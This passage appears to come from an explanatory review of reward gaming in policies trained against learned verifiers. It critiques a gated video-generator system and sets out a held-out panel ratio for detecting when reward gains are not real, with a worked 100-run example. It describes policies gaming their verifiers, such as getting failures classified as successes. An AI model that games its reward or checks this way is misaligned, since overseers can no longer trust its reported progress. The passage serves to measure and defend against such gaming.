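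These figures probably overstate the system's performance. Li and colleagues revised the prompts, tools and rules on these same clips over 16 development versions, and they acknowledge that the results don't establish how well the system works on new ones. The correct answers came from automatic labelling instead of people. The gate also depends on the language model classifying the task as failed, so only what happens after that classification is fixed. A generator that learned to get failures classified as successes would pass.

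Li and colleagues also used the full system to train three video generators, whose scores on a benchmark of questions about robot videos rose by 0.8, 3.1 and 2.9 points. But the team also changed how the generators explore during training, and didn't train any generator with the surprise or the gate removed. The gains therefore show that training with the full combination works, but not how much the surprise or the gate contributed.

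### A panel the policy never trained on

Wan and colleagues propose a test that could measure gaming under any verifier, fixed or learned. The designer scores the policy at the start and end of training, once with the verifier that supplied the reward and once with a panel of other verifiers that the policy never trained against. The result is the ratio

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}},$$

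where $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is the gain according to the training verifier and $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ is the gain according to the panel. A ratio of 1 means that the panel confirms the whole gain. At 0 it confirms none of it, and a negative ratio means that the policy got worse in the panel's view while its reward rose.

Suppose a policy trains with a penalty on surprise, and a run passes if its reward is above some level. Out of 100 runs each time, the results are:

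| | Start of training | End of training | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed by the training verifier | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Passed by the panel | 38 | 48 | 10 |

The ratio is $10/40=0.25$, so the panel confirms a quarter of the apparent improvement. At the end of training, the panel also rejects at least 32 of the 80 runs that the training verifier passed. Wan and colleagues recommend tracking this share throughout training, which would show roughly when the panel and the training verifier began to diverge. The simulators and training methods needed for this already exist.

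The ratio is unreliable when the training verifier's gain is small. If the verifier passes two more runs than before and the panel passes three more, the ratio is 1.5, but a single run could change it substantially. Wan and colleagues therefore want both gains reported next to the ratio. Both scores must also use the same scale, such as the share of runs passed, because a gain in log-likelihood divided by a gain in success rate is not meaningful.

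The choice of panel matters even more. If the training verifier is one version of V-JEPA and the panel consists of other versions, they may all give high scores to a robot that hardly moves, and the ratio could be close to 1 for a policy that does nothing useful. In simulation, a better panel would include a goal test and a safety rule that use the simulator's exact state, along with people who watch some of the runs. The panel also has to stay out of training. A designer who tries 50 penalty weights and keeps the policy that the panel scores highest is also optimising against the panel.
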